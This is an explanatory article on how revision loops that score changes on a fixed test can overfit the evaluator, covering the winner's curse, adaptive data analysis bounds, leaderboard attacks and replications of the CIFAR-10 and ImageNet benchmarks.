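# Overfitting to an evaluator when past results guide revisions to a knowledge base or model

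## How a revision loop works and what can justify a change

Overfitting occurs when someone adjusts a model so closely to one set of data that it performs worse on other data of the same kind. In the textbook case, a curve with as many free parameters as there are data points passes through every point but predicts the next one badly. Overfitting can also happen slowly, as a team revises a trained model or a knowledge base (a store of documents from which a program answers questions). The team tries changes, scores each one on a fixed test, and keeps those that raise the score. Although no single step looks like fitting, the test results determine which changes are kept over many rounds, and the system can end up suiting the test better than it suits its users.

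People have long run such loops by hand. Language models (programs trained to produce text) now run many of them, often under the name "recursive self-improvement". In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) found 173 papers up to mid-October 2026 with that phrase or a close variant in the title or abstract, 153 of them from 2026.

A loop like this can raise the score without improving the system, and it can accumulate accepted changes that nobody has good reason to think are correct.

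### The parts of the loop

In an invented example, a shop runs a program that answers customers' questions from a knowledge base. Under the shop's manual, customers may return unopened goods within 30 days, and the knowledge base initially contains this rule in full. The shop scores the program's answers to 100 questions against an answer key, and a language model proposes edits to the knowledge base.

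The *revised system* is whatever changes over time, here the knowledge base and any prompts, rules or code that belong to it. The *proposer* is the person or program that suggests the next change. The *evaluator* scores a version of the system and may be a question set with an answer key, a judge, a learned scorer or a panel. It uses a finite *evaluation set*, here the shop's 100 questions. An *acceptance rule* determines from the score whether a change stays, and the simplest rule keeps any change that raises the score. The *revision log* lists the changes in order, with the reasons and scores for each decision.

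*STACKFEED* (Gupta, Kirtania and colleagues, 2024) implements a loop of this kind. One of its knowledge bases held 601 documents on Pony, a programming language so rare that language models often write Pony code that does not compile. The system attempts a set of problems, and a language model acting as critic uses the compiler's error messages to work out which documents led to the errors and what each one lacks. Separate editing programs then add, change or delete passages in those documents. The system attempts the problems again and uses the average score to guide its search for the next edit.

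An acceptance rule can require more than a higher score. In *Infinity Machine* (2026), a research agent that revises itself, the acceptance gate rejected a candidate version that scored 0.944 on held-in tasks, which the revision loop could access, against the current version's 0.927. Both versions scored 1.000 on held-out tasks. The candidate cost twice as much to run, and the agent's developers judged the gain to be within noise.

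The log matters because evaluators turn out to have faults. The same developers went back through the recorded runs and found 39 in which a new version had beaten its parent. They needed the log to identify the eight whose gains came wholly or partly from a scorer that they later fixed. *AgentEvolver* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps a fuller record. It archives the exact content of every version, links each observation to the version that produced it, and preserves failed candidates along with the decisions about them.

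### Training, validation and test data

The standard defence against ordinary overfitting in machine learning is to split the data, which Hardt (2025) calls "one simple trick" in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. Builders fit the model to *training data*, then compare candidate versions and choose settings on separate *validation data*. Finally, they measure the chosen version on *test data*, which should have had no part in any earlier choice. The test data is necessary because choosing is a weak form of fitting. The version that scored best on the validation data probably did so partly because those cases happened to suit it.

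In a revision loop, the evaluation set serves as validation data, even if the file is named "test". Zhang and colleagues say that feedback used for another revision becomes development evidence. To learn how good its final system is, the shop needs an *audit*, an assessment whose cases and grader were not used to choose the changes. Chen and colleagues insist that both be separate, since a lenient grader stays lenient on new cases. Of the 90 papers they examined that describe their own system as recursively self-improving, 60% reported an evaluation on tasks not used for selection. A language model did the first reading of those papers. In a random sample that a human coded, the share was 45%.

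Even with a proper split, training and test accuracy may not be comparable. Gupta and colleagues set aside 45 Pony problems for testing, and accuracy on them rose from 30.0% to 37.0%. Accuracy on the 31 training problems reached only 9.7%, or about three problems. This gap is the reverse of what overfitting would produce, but it results from how the team split the problems. They drew the training problems from those the original system had failed and put every problem it had solved into the test set.

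### Score and true value

The *true value* of a system is its expected performance on the whole range of cases it has to handle, judged correctly. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, write it as

$$V(A) = \mathbb{E}_{W \sim Q}[s(A, W)]$$

Here $A$ is the system, $Q$ is the distribution of cases, $W$ is one case drawn from $Q$, and $s(A, W)$ is the system's score on that case, between 0 and 1. Nobody can observe $V$ directly, so the loop relies on the average of $s$ over the evaluation set. A *false acceptance* means keeping a change that does not raise $V$, even if the change is harmless and leaves $V$ the same.

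Chen and colleagues break the score $r$ of a candidate $c$ into three parts:

$$r(c) = u(c) + b(c) + \varepsilon(c)$$

The first term, $u$, is the true value. The second, $b$, is *evaluator bias*, a systematic error such as a judge overrating long answers. The third, $\varepsilon$, is noise, for instance from which cases happened to be in the set. Adding more cases of the same kind reduces the noise but not $b$. Noise is more harmful in a loop because a rule that keeps the top scorer tends to keep lucky candidates. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) reports that, in prompt-rewriting experiments with 16 test items, the winner's advantage on fresh items was only 1 to 51% of its measured advantage.

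The shop's evaluator is itself biased. It grades answers by their word overlap with the key, using a common measure called F1. *BOS Summary* (2026) gives the formula as $F_1 = 2PR/(P+R)$, where precision $P$ is the share of the answer's words that also occur in the key, and recall $R$ is the share of the key's words that also occur in the answer. Suppose 12 of the 100 questions ask how long customers have to return something, and the key for all 12 is "within 30 days". Every version below contains all three key words, so recall is always 1, and each extra word lowers precision. The other 88 questions contribute a constant 62 points.

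| Version | Answer to the 12 questions | F1 | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | within 30 days for unopened goods | 0.67 | 70.0 |
| Edit 1 | within 30 days if unopened | 0.75 | 71.0 |
| Edit 2 | within 30 days, unopened | 0.86 | 72.3 |
| Edit 3 | within 30 days | 1.00 | 74.0 |

The simple acceptance rule keeps all three edits. Real evaluators have the same quirk. *A corrective agentic hybrid RAG and an operations-grounded evaluation* (2026) tests a question-answering system for a scientific facility. It notes that long operational answers score lower on precision when compared with short reference answers, and that word overlap understates how many of the answers are correct.

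Suppose that 3 in every 100 real customers ask about goods they have already opened, but no test question does. This could be chance, since a random draw of 100 questions would miss the topic about 5% of the time, or the person who wrote the test may not have thought of it. Every version in the table gives a correct answer about the time limit, but after Edit 3 the program also tells customers with opened goods that they have 30 days. The score has risen by 4 points even though the true value has fallen by 3.

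### Source evidence and outcome evidence

The shop could justify keeping an edit with two kinds of evidence. *Source evidence* is the document, observation or argument that supports the content of the edit. *Outcome evidence* is the fact that the score rose after the edit.

Edits 1 and 2 have both kinds of evidence, because the manual still supports every word and the score went up. Edit 3 has only outcome evidence, because the manual doesn't support a returns rule without the condition. Putting "unopened" back would be the opposite case. The manual fully supports that change, but it would lower the score by 1.7 points, so the acceptance rule would reject it. A loop that uses only outcome evidence will not undo Edit 3 until someone changes the test.

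According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), a new algorithm in machine learning is justified largely by beating the best earlier result on a relevant benchmark. Relying on outcome evidence is reasonable for an algorithm because there is usually no document to consult on whether a particular design will work. The entries in a knowledge base, however, contain claims that a person can check against other evidence.

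Builders of memory systems for language models have tried both kinds of acceptance rule. *COUNTERMEM* (2026) uses outcome evidence. A correction to a past action can enter memory only if the corrected action, started from the same situation, yields a measured gain above 0.05. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) uses source evidence, and has a language model check each new entry against the history it came from. Such a rule depends on how well the model checks, and the check performed poorly. Qwen, one of the models tested, let in about 90% of the entries that the history supported, but also 85% of the unsupported ones when it looked only at the cited passages, and 77% with the fuller history and the most detailed procedure. With only 78 unsupported entries in the sample, the difference between 85% and 77% could be chance.

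Requiring sources may not improve the score. *MemMend* (2026) compared two ways of repairing draft answers, using the same 886 questions and the same available evidence. One required the editing program to give the location of its evidence. This requirement changed F1 by −0.18 points and brought no clear benefit in a judge's ratings. A separate check of 250 questions did not establish that it reduced unsupported additions. The locations still help a person inspect a repair, but a loop that chose its own rules by score would have no basis for keeping the requirement.

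### Three questions about a finished loop

Someone reviewing the shop's loop can ask whether the score is inflated (it rose by more than the true value did), whether the final system is better than the one it replaced, and whether each change in the log is justified. For the three edits in the table, the score is inflated, the system is worse, and the third edit is unjustified.

These answers can differ if the story changes slightly. Suppose a fourth edit, supported by the manual, corrects a wrong delivery charge, and 5 in 100 questions depend on that charge, both in the test and among customers. The score is now 9 points above the start and the true value is 2 points above. The score is still inflated, but the system is better than it was. An audit that compared only the first and last versions would be favourable, and the false returns rule would stay in the knowledge base.

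If the loop instead stops after Edit 2, the score has risen by 2.3 points without any real improvement. The score is therefore inflated, and both edits are false acceptances in the statistical sense, even though their statements about returns contain no errors.

In a last variant, the proposer has no document to go on but writes that the shop's telephone line closes at eight, which happens to be true. The score and the true value rise by the same amount, and the log now contains a guess. People disagree about whether the rise in the score can justify the entry, and the answer depends partly on how many other guesses the proposer tried first.

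*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model that rewrote its accumulated notes at every step. At one step the notes shrank from 18,282 tokens (word fragments) to 122, and accuracy fell from 66.7% to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the model reached with no notes. The loss was less obvious in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), where one rewrite merged 50 items into a single ten-step procedure and dropped the conditions under which each piece of advice applied. The merged memory still performed better than no memory, so a check that compared only those two would have missed the loss.

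### Leaked answers and outdated answers

People often confuse this kind of overfitting with *contamination*, which *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) defines as the presence of test examples, or near-duplicates of them, in a model's training data. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) trained small models on data that included a mathematics test. It estimates that a single copy of the test let a model reach a lower error than any amount of computing on clean data would have.

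Nothing like that happened in the shop. The total score after each edit was enough to guide the proposer, even if it never read a test question or its key. *BAITBENCH* (2026) lists repeated queries to the same held-out data separately from overlap between training and test examples. Others group the two together. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), for example, describes the gradual selection of methods that suit a benchmark as "effectively contaminating" it. The distinction matters in practice because searching the training data for leaked questions would find nothing in the shop's case. Writing new questions about the time limit would not help either, because with the same short key they would reward Edit 3 just as much.

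The other confusion arises when the world changes after someone writes the test. Suppose the shop cuts its return period to 14 days and updates the knowledge base but not the answer key. The grader now marks down a correct answer. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) examines this problem in five widely used tests of factual knowledge. A loop that relied on an outdated key could reject the correct update. But this fault begins when the policy changes, and correcting the key removes it. The fault behind Edit 3 was there from the start and would remain after the correction, because "within 14 days" would still score higher than "within 14 days for unopened goods".

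## Why scores rise when one test guides many revisions

The shop's score rose because its answer key favoured short answers. Scores in a revision loop also rise by chance, even when the evaluator grades every answer correctly. Sun and colleagues distinguish three causes of false acceptance. First, a loop that keeps the best-scoring of several candidates tends to keep a lucky one. Second, a loop that runs many comparisons will get some wrong. The third cause is adaptive dependence, in which the proposer uses earlier results from an evaluation set to design new candidates, which then do well on that set partly because they fit its particular cases.

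Using new cases in every round would remove adaptive dependence, but a candidate could still get lucky on a finite set of cases, and any comparison could still give the wrong result. Standard statistical corrections address these two problems by requiring stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows. Suppose each test has a 5% chance of passing a useless change. Over 20 independent tests of useless changes, the chance of at least one false acceptance is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each change has to pass at the 0.25% level. The usual corrections assume that nobody used the evaluation set to design the candidates, which is not true when a loop reuses its test to guide revisions.

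### Choosing the best of several candidates

Leave evaluator bias aside and write a candidate's score as $r(c) = u(c) + e(c)$, its true value plus an error that averages zero for any candidate fixed in advance. The loop scores several candidates and keeps the one with the highest score, $c^*$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[r(c^*)] = \mathbb{E}\big[\max_i\,(u_i + e_i)\big] \;\ge\; \max_i u_i \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[u(c^*)]$$

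The first inequality holds because the highest score is at least as high as the truly best candidate's score, which is correct on average. The second holds because the chosen candidate cannot be truly better than the best one. So the winner's score is too high on average whenever luck affects the choice, even though each candidate's score is unbiased on its own.

This effect is called the *winner's curse*, after auctions in which the bidder who most overestimates an item wins it and pays too much. Decision analysts call it the *optimizer's curse*, because someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to be worth less than estimated. The effect is also well known in machine learning. Sun and colleagues cite Cawley and Talbot (2010), among others, for the tendency to select candidates whose advantage is overstated by chance. *Generalization in Adaptive Data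 Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) also cites Cawley and Talbot on overfitting to held-out test data.

On a test of 100 questions, the score of a system with a true accuracy of 70% has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3 / 100}$, or 4.6 percentage points. Suppose the current version's true accuracy is 72% and a candidate's is 70%. If their errors are independent, the worse candidate outscores the current version about 38% of the time.

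Testing more candidates in each round makes false acceptances more likely and inflates the highest score further. In one experiment, Sun and colleagues let their proposer submit up to eight candidates per round. If all eight were exactly as good as the current version, each of the nine would have the same chance of scoring highest, so the loop would falsely accept a candidate in eight rounds out of nine. On the 100-question test, the highest of the nine scores would be about 6.8 points too high on average.

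### A loop in which nothing works

Chen and colleagues calculate what happens when no proposal changes the system's true value. Their loop scores a starting system and $N$ proposals on one fixed set of cases, and it keeps a proposal whenever it scores higher than the current version. The scoring errors are independent and come from the same continuous distribution, so no two scores are equal.

Count the starting system's score as the first. Each of the first $i$ scores is equally likely to be the highest of them, so the $i$-th score sets a new record with probability $1/i$. The expected number of accepted proposals is therefore

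$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{N+1}$$

This sum is about 2.9 for 25 proposals, 4.2 for 99, and 6.5 for 1,000, so acceptances become rare as the record gets harder to beat.

The final version has the highest of all $N+1$ scores. If the errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the highest of 100 scores is on average $2.51\sigma$ above the true value. The starting score is correct on average, so the measured gain should average $2.51\sigma$. An audit with an unbiased grader should show an average gain of zero.

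For the 100-question test at 70% true accuracy, 2.51 times 4.6 points is about 11.5 points. The revision log would typically contain about four accepted changes and a score in the low eighties, even though the system had not improved.

Most loops would show less than this, because successive versions of a system tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. If the test happens to contain easy questions, both versions benefit, and the shared luck cancels when the loop compares them. Only the questions on which the two versions have different outcomes matter. Let $d$ be the share of such questions. Sun and colleagues use this disagreement rate to work out how small an improvement a test can detect. For two equally good versions, the difference between their scores on $n$ questions has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{d/n}$. If all 100 versions resemble one another to the same degree, the expected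 spurious gain becomes

$$2.51\,\sqrt{\frac{d}{2n}}$$

Two versions with 70% accuracy and independent errors disagree on 42% of questions, which again gives 11.5 points. If they disagree on 10% of questions, the figure falls to 5.6 points, and at 4% it falls to 3.5 points. These figures treat scores as continuous. On a real test of 100 questions, some scores would tie, and a rule that accepts a change only if the score rises would accept slightly fewer changes. In the extreme case that Chen and colleagues mention, all versions make the same errors and the loop accepts no changes.

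They describe their result as a reference point, not an upper bound. A real loop can gain more than 11.5 points from noise, even when each version is almost identical to the one before it.

### Edits that build on earlier luck

In the null loop, a proposal's luck is independent of the luck of the version it would replace. Most real loops edit the version they last kept, so luck can accumulate.

Suppose the shop's knowledge base covers 100 narrow topics, and the test has one question on each. Each proposal rewrites one randomly chosen topic. The old and new texts each produce a correct answer for 70% of customers who ask about that topic, so the true value never changes. The results of successive versions differ on at most one test question.

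The loop keeps a rewrite whenever it turns a wrong answer on the test into a right one and rejects all others, including those that would turn a right answer into a wrong one. If the system starts with 30 wrong answers, each proposal reduces the expected number of wrong answers by 0.7%. After 99 proposals, the expected number is $30 \times 0.993^{99}$, or about 15. The score has risen from 70 to about 85, and the loop has kept about 15 useless edits. No single edit gained more than one point, but each new version kept the chance gains from all the edits before it.

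The loop could instead score both the current version and the proposed rewrite on 100 new questions in every round. The rewrite would then win if the old text failed the new question on that topic and the new text passed it, which happens with probability 0.3 × 0.7, or 21%. The loop would keep about 21 useless edits, more than before. But the current version's average score on each new set would stay at 70, because luck on one set does not carry over to the next. New questions keep the score from drifting from the true value, but the loop still needs a stricter acceptance rule to reject useless edits.

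People reuse tests because using new questions for every round often makes each test too small to be useful. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014) point out in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* that using fresh data for every step divides the available cases by the number of steps. If the shop had 1,000 questions and wanted 100 rounds, it could use only ten per round, and the standard deviation of a score would be 14.5 points.

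### A majority vote among random guesses

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) gives a more striking example of adaptive dependence. In machine learning competitions like those run by Kaggle, teams submit predicted labels and a public leaderboard shows how many are correct. An analyst can climb such a leaderboard without looking at the data.

Suppose each of 1,000 hidden labels is the result of a fair coin flip, so nobody can predict new labels of this kind with better than 50% accuracy. The analyst submits 100 lists of random guesses and sees their scores, which have a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.25/1000}$, or 1.58 points. The best of the 100 should score about 50 + 2.51 × 1.58, or 54%, through the winner's curse alone.

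Blum and Hardt's analyst then discards every list that scored below half and takes a majority vote of the rest on each label. With these numbers, the vote would score about 57%. The analyst can do better by flipping every guess in the poor lists instead of discarding them, since a list that is right on 48% of labels then becomes right on 52%.

After the flipping, each list scores above 50% by the size of its chance deviation, which for a normal distribution averages 0.80 standard deviations, or 1.26 points here. Each list is therefore right on any one label with an average probability of 51.26%, and the expected number of correct votes out of 100 is 51.26. The standard deviation of that number is 5, so a tie, at 50 votes, is a quarter of a standard deviation below the mean. A normal variable exceeds such a point about 60% of the time, so the vote scores about 60% on the test. It scores 50%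 on new labels.

The same calculation for $k$ lists and $n$ labels gives an expected score of about $\Phi(0.80\sqrt{k/n})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With 1,000 labels, the expected scores are:

| Random lists submitted | Best single list | Majority vote after flipping | Accuracy on new labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 54.0% | 60.0% | 50% |
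| 400 | 54.7% | 69.3% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 55.1% | 78.8% | 50% |

Submitting ten times as many lists hardly helps an analyst who keeps only the best one, while one who combines them gains nearly 19 points more.

Blum and Hardt tested their version on 12,000 simulated labels, using 4,000 for the leaderboard. The vote's leaderboard score was strongly inflated, while its accuracy on the other 8,000 labels stayed close to 50%. Rounding the published scores gives little protection unless the rounding is coarse, because the construction still works when each score is off by as much as $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 1.6 percentage points for 4,000 labels.

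Only the last step of the procedure, combining the lists, depends on the scores. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) note in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* that the submissions in a similar vote of their own are independent of one another until the analyst combines them at the end. That one step is enough to make an ordinary correction for multiple tests fail. A list fixed in advance would score 60% on 1,000 coin flips with a probability of about one in eight billion. Multiplying by 101, for the 100 random lists and the vote, gives about one in 75 million, so the vote's result would still look highly significant after a Bonferroni correction.

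A team improving a prompt may do something similar without noticing. It tries 100 small changes one at a time and combines those that seem to help in the next version. Some of these changes may really help, but the combined prompt's score also includes chance gains from the others.

### How quickly the error can grow

For $k$ candidates fixed in advance and $n$ cases, Blum and Hardt give a standard bound on the probability that any score is wrong by more than $\varepsilon$:

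$$\Pr\{\text{some error exceeds } \varepsilon\} \le 2k\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$$

Solving for $\varepsilon$ shows that the largest error grows roughly as $\sqrt{\log k / n}$. With 100 candidates and 1,000 cases, there is at least a 95% chance that every score is within 6.4 points of its true value. With 10,000 candidates, the margin grows only to 8.0 points.

When candidates depend on earlier scores, the worst-case error grows as $\sqrt{k/n}$ for $k$ candidates and $n$ test cases. Feldman and colleagues state this rate and the one for fixed candidates, and note that an attack can reach the adaptive rate, as the majority vote does. To go from 100 candidates to 10,000 without a larger margin of error, a tester needs about 1.6 times as many cases if the candidates are fixed, and 100 times as many in the worst case if they are adaptive.

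According to Chen and colleagues, studies of Kaggle competitions and the image-recognition benchmark ImageNet report less overfitting than the worst-case theory allows. Feldman and colleagues offer one explanation, which is that overfitting is harder when there are more possible labels. ImageNet has 1,000 categories, while coin-flip labels have only two values. They prove that with $m$ equally likely labels, an attacker needs at least on the order of $m$ times as many submissions to obtain the same bias, as long as the number of submissions is small compared with $n/m$.

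They also attacked ImageNet directly, starting from a good model's predictions. After 5,000 submissions against 50,000 test images, their best method had inflated the score by about 3%. The coin-flip example had the same one-to-ten ratio of submissions to cases, but there the vote gained 10 points. They think a well-meaning practitioner is unlikely to carry out such an elaborate attack by accident.

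The shop can take only limited comfort from this argument. Feldman and colleagues explain that what matters is how many answers remain plausible for the difficult cases, not how many the format permits. A customer's question has countless possible replies in English, but once a competent model has narrowed them to "14 days" and "30 days", guessing again means choosing between two labels. The loop that rewrote one topic at a time also didn't need an elaborate attack.

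### Can a cleverer evaluator prevent it?

The adaptive rate applies when the evaluator reports the plain average over its cases. An evaluator could instead add random noise to each score or withhold some scores. In *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard*, Hardt and Ullman (2014) ask whether any such method could keep its answers accurate no matter how the questions depend on earlier answers.

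In Hardt and Ullman's model, an analyst asks what proportion of a population has some property, and an evaluator with $n$ sampled cases must answer within a small fixed error. If the analyst fixes the questions in advance, the evaluator can answer exponentially many of them accurately. If the questions are adaptive, meaning they can depend on earlier answers, Hardt and Ullman prove that no computationally efficient evaluator can stay accurate for more than roughly $n^3$ of them. *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2014) lowered this limit to roughly $n^2$. It can't be lowered much further, because Dwork and colleagues had already found an efficient method that answers about $n^2$ adaptive questions accurately by adding noise.

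In Hardt and Ullman's proof, an analyst recovers the evaluator's sample one case at a time. In each round, the analyst asks about $n^2$ questions, designed so that accurate answers reveal one of the cases. The analyst excludes that case from later questions and starts again. After nearly $n$ rounds, only a handful of cases remain unrevealed, and the analyst can easily find a question that the evaluator answers inaccurately.

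The theorem assumes that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of cryptography relies on them. The theorem also assumes that the analyst knows the population in advance and is trying to make the evaluator fail, and that each case contains enough detail that the sample cannot cover most of the possibilities.

Few revision loops will come near this limit. For a test of 1,000 cases, $n^2$ is a million evaluations, and a loop that reports plain averages can overfit badly after a few hundred. The theorem still means that no efficient evaluator can guarantee accurate answers to unlimited adaptive questions, so a guarantee for a long loop has to restrict the questions or cover less. Blum and Hardt's own method, for example, guarantees an accurate score only for the best submission so far.

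### Limiting what the proposer learns

A counting argument in the 2015 paper by Dwork and colleagues connects the two growth rates. Suppose the results a proposer has seen amount to $k$ yes-or-no answers. It could then have seen at most $2^k$ different records. If the record alone determines the next candidate, there are at most $2^k$ possible candidates, and anyone could in principle list them before drawing the evaluation set. The bound for fixed candidates therefore applies to this list. Since the logarithm of $2^k$ is proportional to $k$, the error grows as $\sqrt{k/n}$.

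Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, give a more precise version. Let $T$ be the candidate that the analyst finally chooses, $\phi_T$ its measured score and $\mu_T$ its true value. Then

$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}[\phi_T - \mu_T]\,\big| \le \sigma\sqrt{2\,I(T;\phi)}$$

Here $\phi$ is the list of measured scores of all the candidates the analyst could have chosen, and $\sigma$ measures the size of their errors, which for normal errors is the standard deviation. $I(T;\phi)$ is the *mutual information* between the choice and the scores, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. If the analyst chose without regard to the data, the mutual information and the average bias are both zero.

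The earlier coin-flip results stay below the formula's limits. Choosing the best of 100 equally good lists uses $\log 100$ units of information, about 6.6 bits, which limits the average bias to 4.8 points. The actual average was 4.0. The majority vote depends on whether each list scored above or below half, which is at most 100 bits of information. This limits the average bias to 18.6 points, and the actual bias was 10.

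The bound depends on how strongly chance affects the choice, not directly on how many candidates the analyst tried. If one candidate is 20 points better than all the others, a loop would choose it on almost any set of questions. The choice then contains little information about this particular set, and the winner's score is nearly right. When the candidates are almost equally good, the choice depends mostly on luck, and the bias is larger. If a loop finds its big improvements early, its later gains will therefore tend to be more overstated relative to their true size.

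The kind of feedback a loop uses limits how much each test run can reveal. If a test has 100 questions, each marked right or wrong, the total score has 101 possible values and conveys at most 6.7 bits, while a list of the failed questions can convey up to 100 bits.

Even when the scores are completely hidden, the acceptance decisions reveal something about the evaluation set, as Sun and colleagues observe. The decisions often reveal little. If a loop accepts exactly four of 99 proposals, there are about 3.8 million possible patterns of acceptance, so 22 bits are enough to identify the one that occurred.

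### Overfitting without cheating

A person can produce the effects described here without knowing or intending it, even by trying a single change. By contrast, someone who copies the answer key into the knowledge base knows that the resulting score is false.

Suppose the shop's 100 test questions cover 20 topics, with five questions on each, and the system's true accuracy is 70% on every topic. A developer finds the topic with the most failures and rewrites the material on it once. She tests the edit once and keeps it if the score rises.

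With 20 topics, chance alone will make one of them look bad. The worst topic will average only 1.5 correct answers out of five, even though its true accuracy is the same as the others'. If the developer rewrites the text for that topic and the rewrite is useless, the new text will still average 3.5 correct answers, so the score will rise by two answers on average. The developer will keep the useless edit about 89% of the time. If the rewrite really raises accuracy on the topic from 70% to 80%, the true gain is half an answer, but the expected measured gain is 2.5.

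She tested only one candidate, but she chose it based on the data. If the failures had been about delivery charges instead of returns, she would have rewritten the section on delivery charges. Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken called this problem "the garden of forking paths" in 2013. They argued that a researcher who states a hypothesis ahead of time and runs only one analysis may still have a multiple-comparisons problem, because different data would have led to a different analysis.

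The 2015 paper by Dwork and colleagues describes a simulation of an ordinary two-step analysis by the statistician David Freedman. He selected the variables that seemed related to an outcome, then fitted a regression to the same data using only those variables. The relationships appeared significant even though none existed.

Some uses of the data cause much less bias than others. Russo and Zou imagine an analyst looking for a gene related to weight loss. He plots the average activity of all the genes to decide which time points to study, discards the genes that are rarely active, and reports the gene with the strongest correlation. Russo and Zou expect the plot to cause much less bias than the last step because it reveals little about the chance correlation of any one gene. Similarly, a developer who reads the test results only to learn whether answers are generally too long risks less overfitting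 than one who edits the passage behind each failed question.

We can't tell from the shop's revision log how much of the developer's edit's success was luck. The log contains one proposal, one test and one acceptance, so correcting for the number of tests would change nothing. A full correction would have to account for all the edits she would have written if she had seen different failures. In their 2014 paper, Dwork and colleagues say that such a correction is possible for simple studies but often impractical for complicated ones.

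## How much overfitting to reused tests has been measured

Reused tests have held up much better in practice than worst-case theory guarantees. Machine learning researchers have competed openly on the same public benchmarks for a decade, choosing models by their scores, without much sign of overfitting. That record might be a reason for the shop to worry less about its 100 questions, but its loop may not have much in common with those benchmarks.

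### New images for old benchmarks

Researchers had competed on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled photographs, for almost ten years. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set for each, following the original procedure as closely as they could. They took new CIFAR-10 images from the same larger collection as the old ones, and new ImageNet images from photographs uploaded to Flickr in a similar period. Two of the researchers labelled the CIFAR-10 images, as students had done for the original, and paid online workers labelled the candidate images for ImageNet under the original instructions. The team then tested models from a decade of research on 2,000 new CIFAR-10 images and 10,000 new ImageNet images.

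| Benchmark and model | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, best model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10, random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 31 | 31 |
| ImageNet, PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet, NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

All the models were less accurate on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and roughly 11 to 14 on ImageNet. Recht and colleagues equate the ImageNet drop with about five years of progress.

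To find the cause, they split the change in a model's error rate $L$ into three parts:

$$L_S - L_{S'} = (L_S - L_D) + (L_D - L_{D'}) + (L_{D'} - L_{S'})$$

Here $S$ and $S'$ are the old and new test sets, and $D$ and $D'$ are the distributions they came from. The first difference is the *adaptivity gap*, the effect of tuning models on the old test. The second is the *distribution gap*, which arises if the new images are systematically harder. The third is sampling error. For 10,000 images, it is at most about one point either way with 95% confidence, which is far too small to explain the fall.

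The first two gaps can't be separated by looking at a single model, but comparing older and newer models can help. Newer models had more opportunity to adapt to the old test, so if adaptation caused the drop in accuracy, they should have lost more, but they lost less. Each extra point of accuracy on the old test corresponded to 1.69 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.11 on the new ImageNet test. The researchers could also recover the old ImageNet scores almost exactly by using only the easiest of the new candidate images. They concluded that the new images were slightly harder and that adaptive overfitting was an unlikely explanation for the drop.

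This is strong evidence against the idea that most of the later progress was illusory, but weaker evidence against a small amount of overfitting. Harder images tend to lower weak models' scores more than strong models' scores. This steepens the line and could mask a modest inflation of the later scores. Inflation that affected all the models equally wouldn't change the slope.

Kaggle competitions allow a more direct comparison, because their organisers score entries on one set of cases during the competition and on a separate set at the end. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) compared the rankings from the two sets in over a hundred competitions. It found little evidence of substantial overfitting across a broad range of them, according to *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026). Kaggle contestants have a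 reason to avoid overfitting to the first set, because the second set decides the final ranking, but this incentive is absent from a loop that accepts changes by their score on one set.

### Lower scores and changed rankings

An acceptance rule compares two versions of a system. If both score ten points lower on a new test, the rule's decision is still right, and the lower scores matter only to someone who wants to know how good the system is. The decision is wrong when the two versions rank in the opposite order on the new test.

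On the image benchmarks, few models moved far in the rankings between the old and new images. But most differences between models were large compared with the noise. AlexNet trailed the best ImageNet model by 26 points, a gap too large for chance to plausibly reverse. PNASNet led NASNet by only 0.4 points on the old images, and NASNet ranked ahead on the new ones, though their rounded accuracies were equal.

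Most decisions in a revision loop are of the second kind. Each of the shop's edits gained between 1 and 2 points on a test with a standard deviation of 4.6. A stable ranking of models built by many teams over a decade is weak evidence that such a test can rank two versions of one knowledge base.

### Similar models and ordinary analysts

One of several explanations for the mild overfitting, from Feldman and colleagues, is that having many possible labels makes overfitting harder. This helps explain the results on ImageNet but not on CIFAR-10, which has only ten categories.

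In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania and colleagues (2019) argue that the models people submit in practice tend to make very similar predictions. As in the null loop, errors that two models share cancel in a comparison, so choosing the higher-scoring model selects less for luck. Bertran and colleagues describe the 2019 result as error bounds that improve when every pair of candidates mostly agrees.

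This explanation fits a field where many teams train similar models on the same data, but it gives less reassurance about a series of edits to one system. The loop that rewrote one topic at a time gained 15 points from accumulated luck, even though successive versions were nearly identical.

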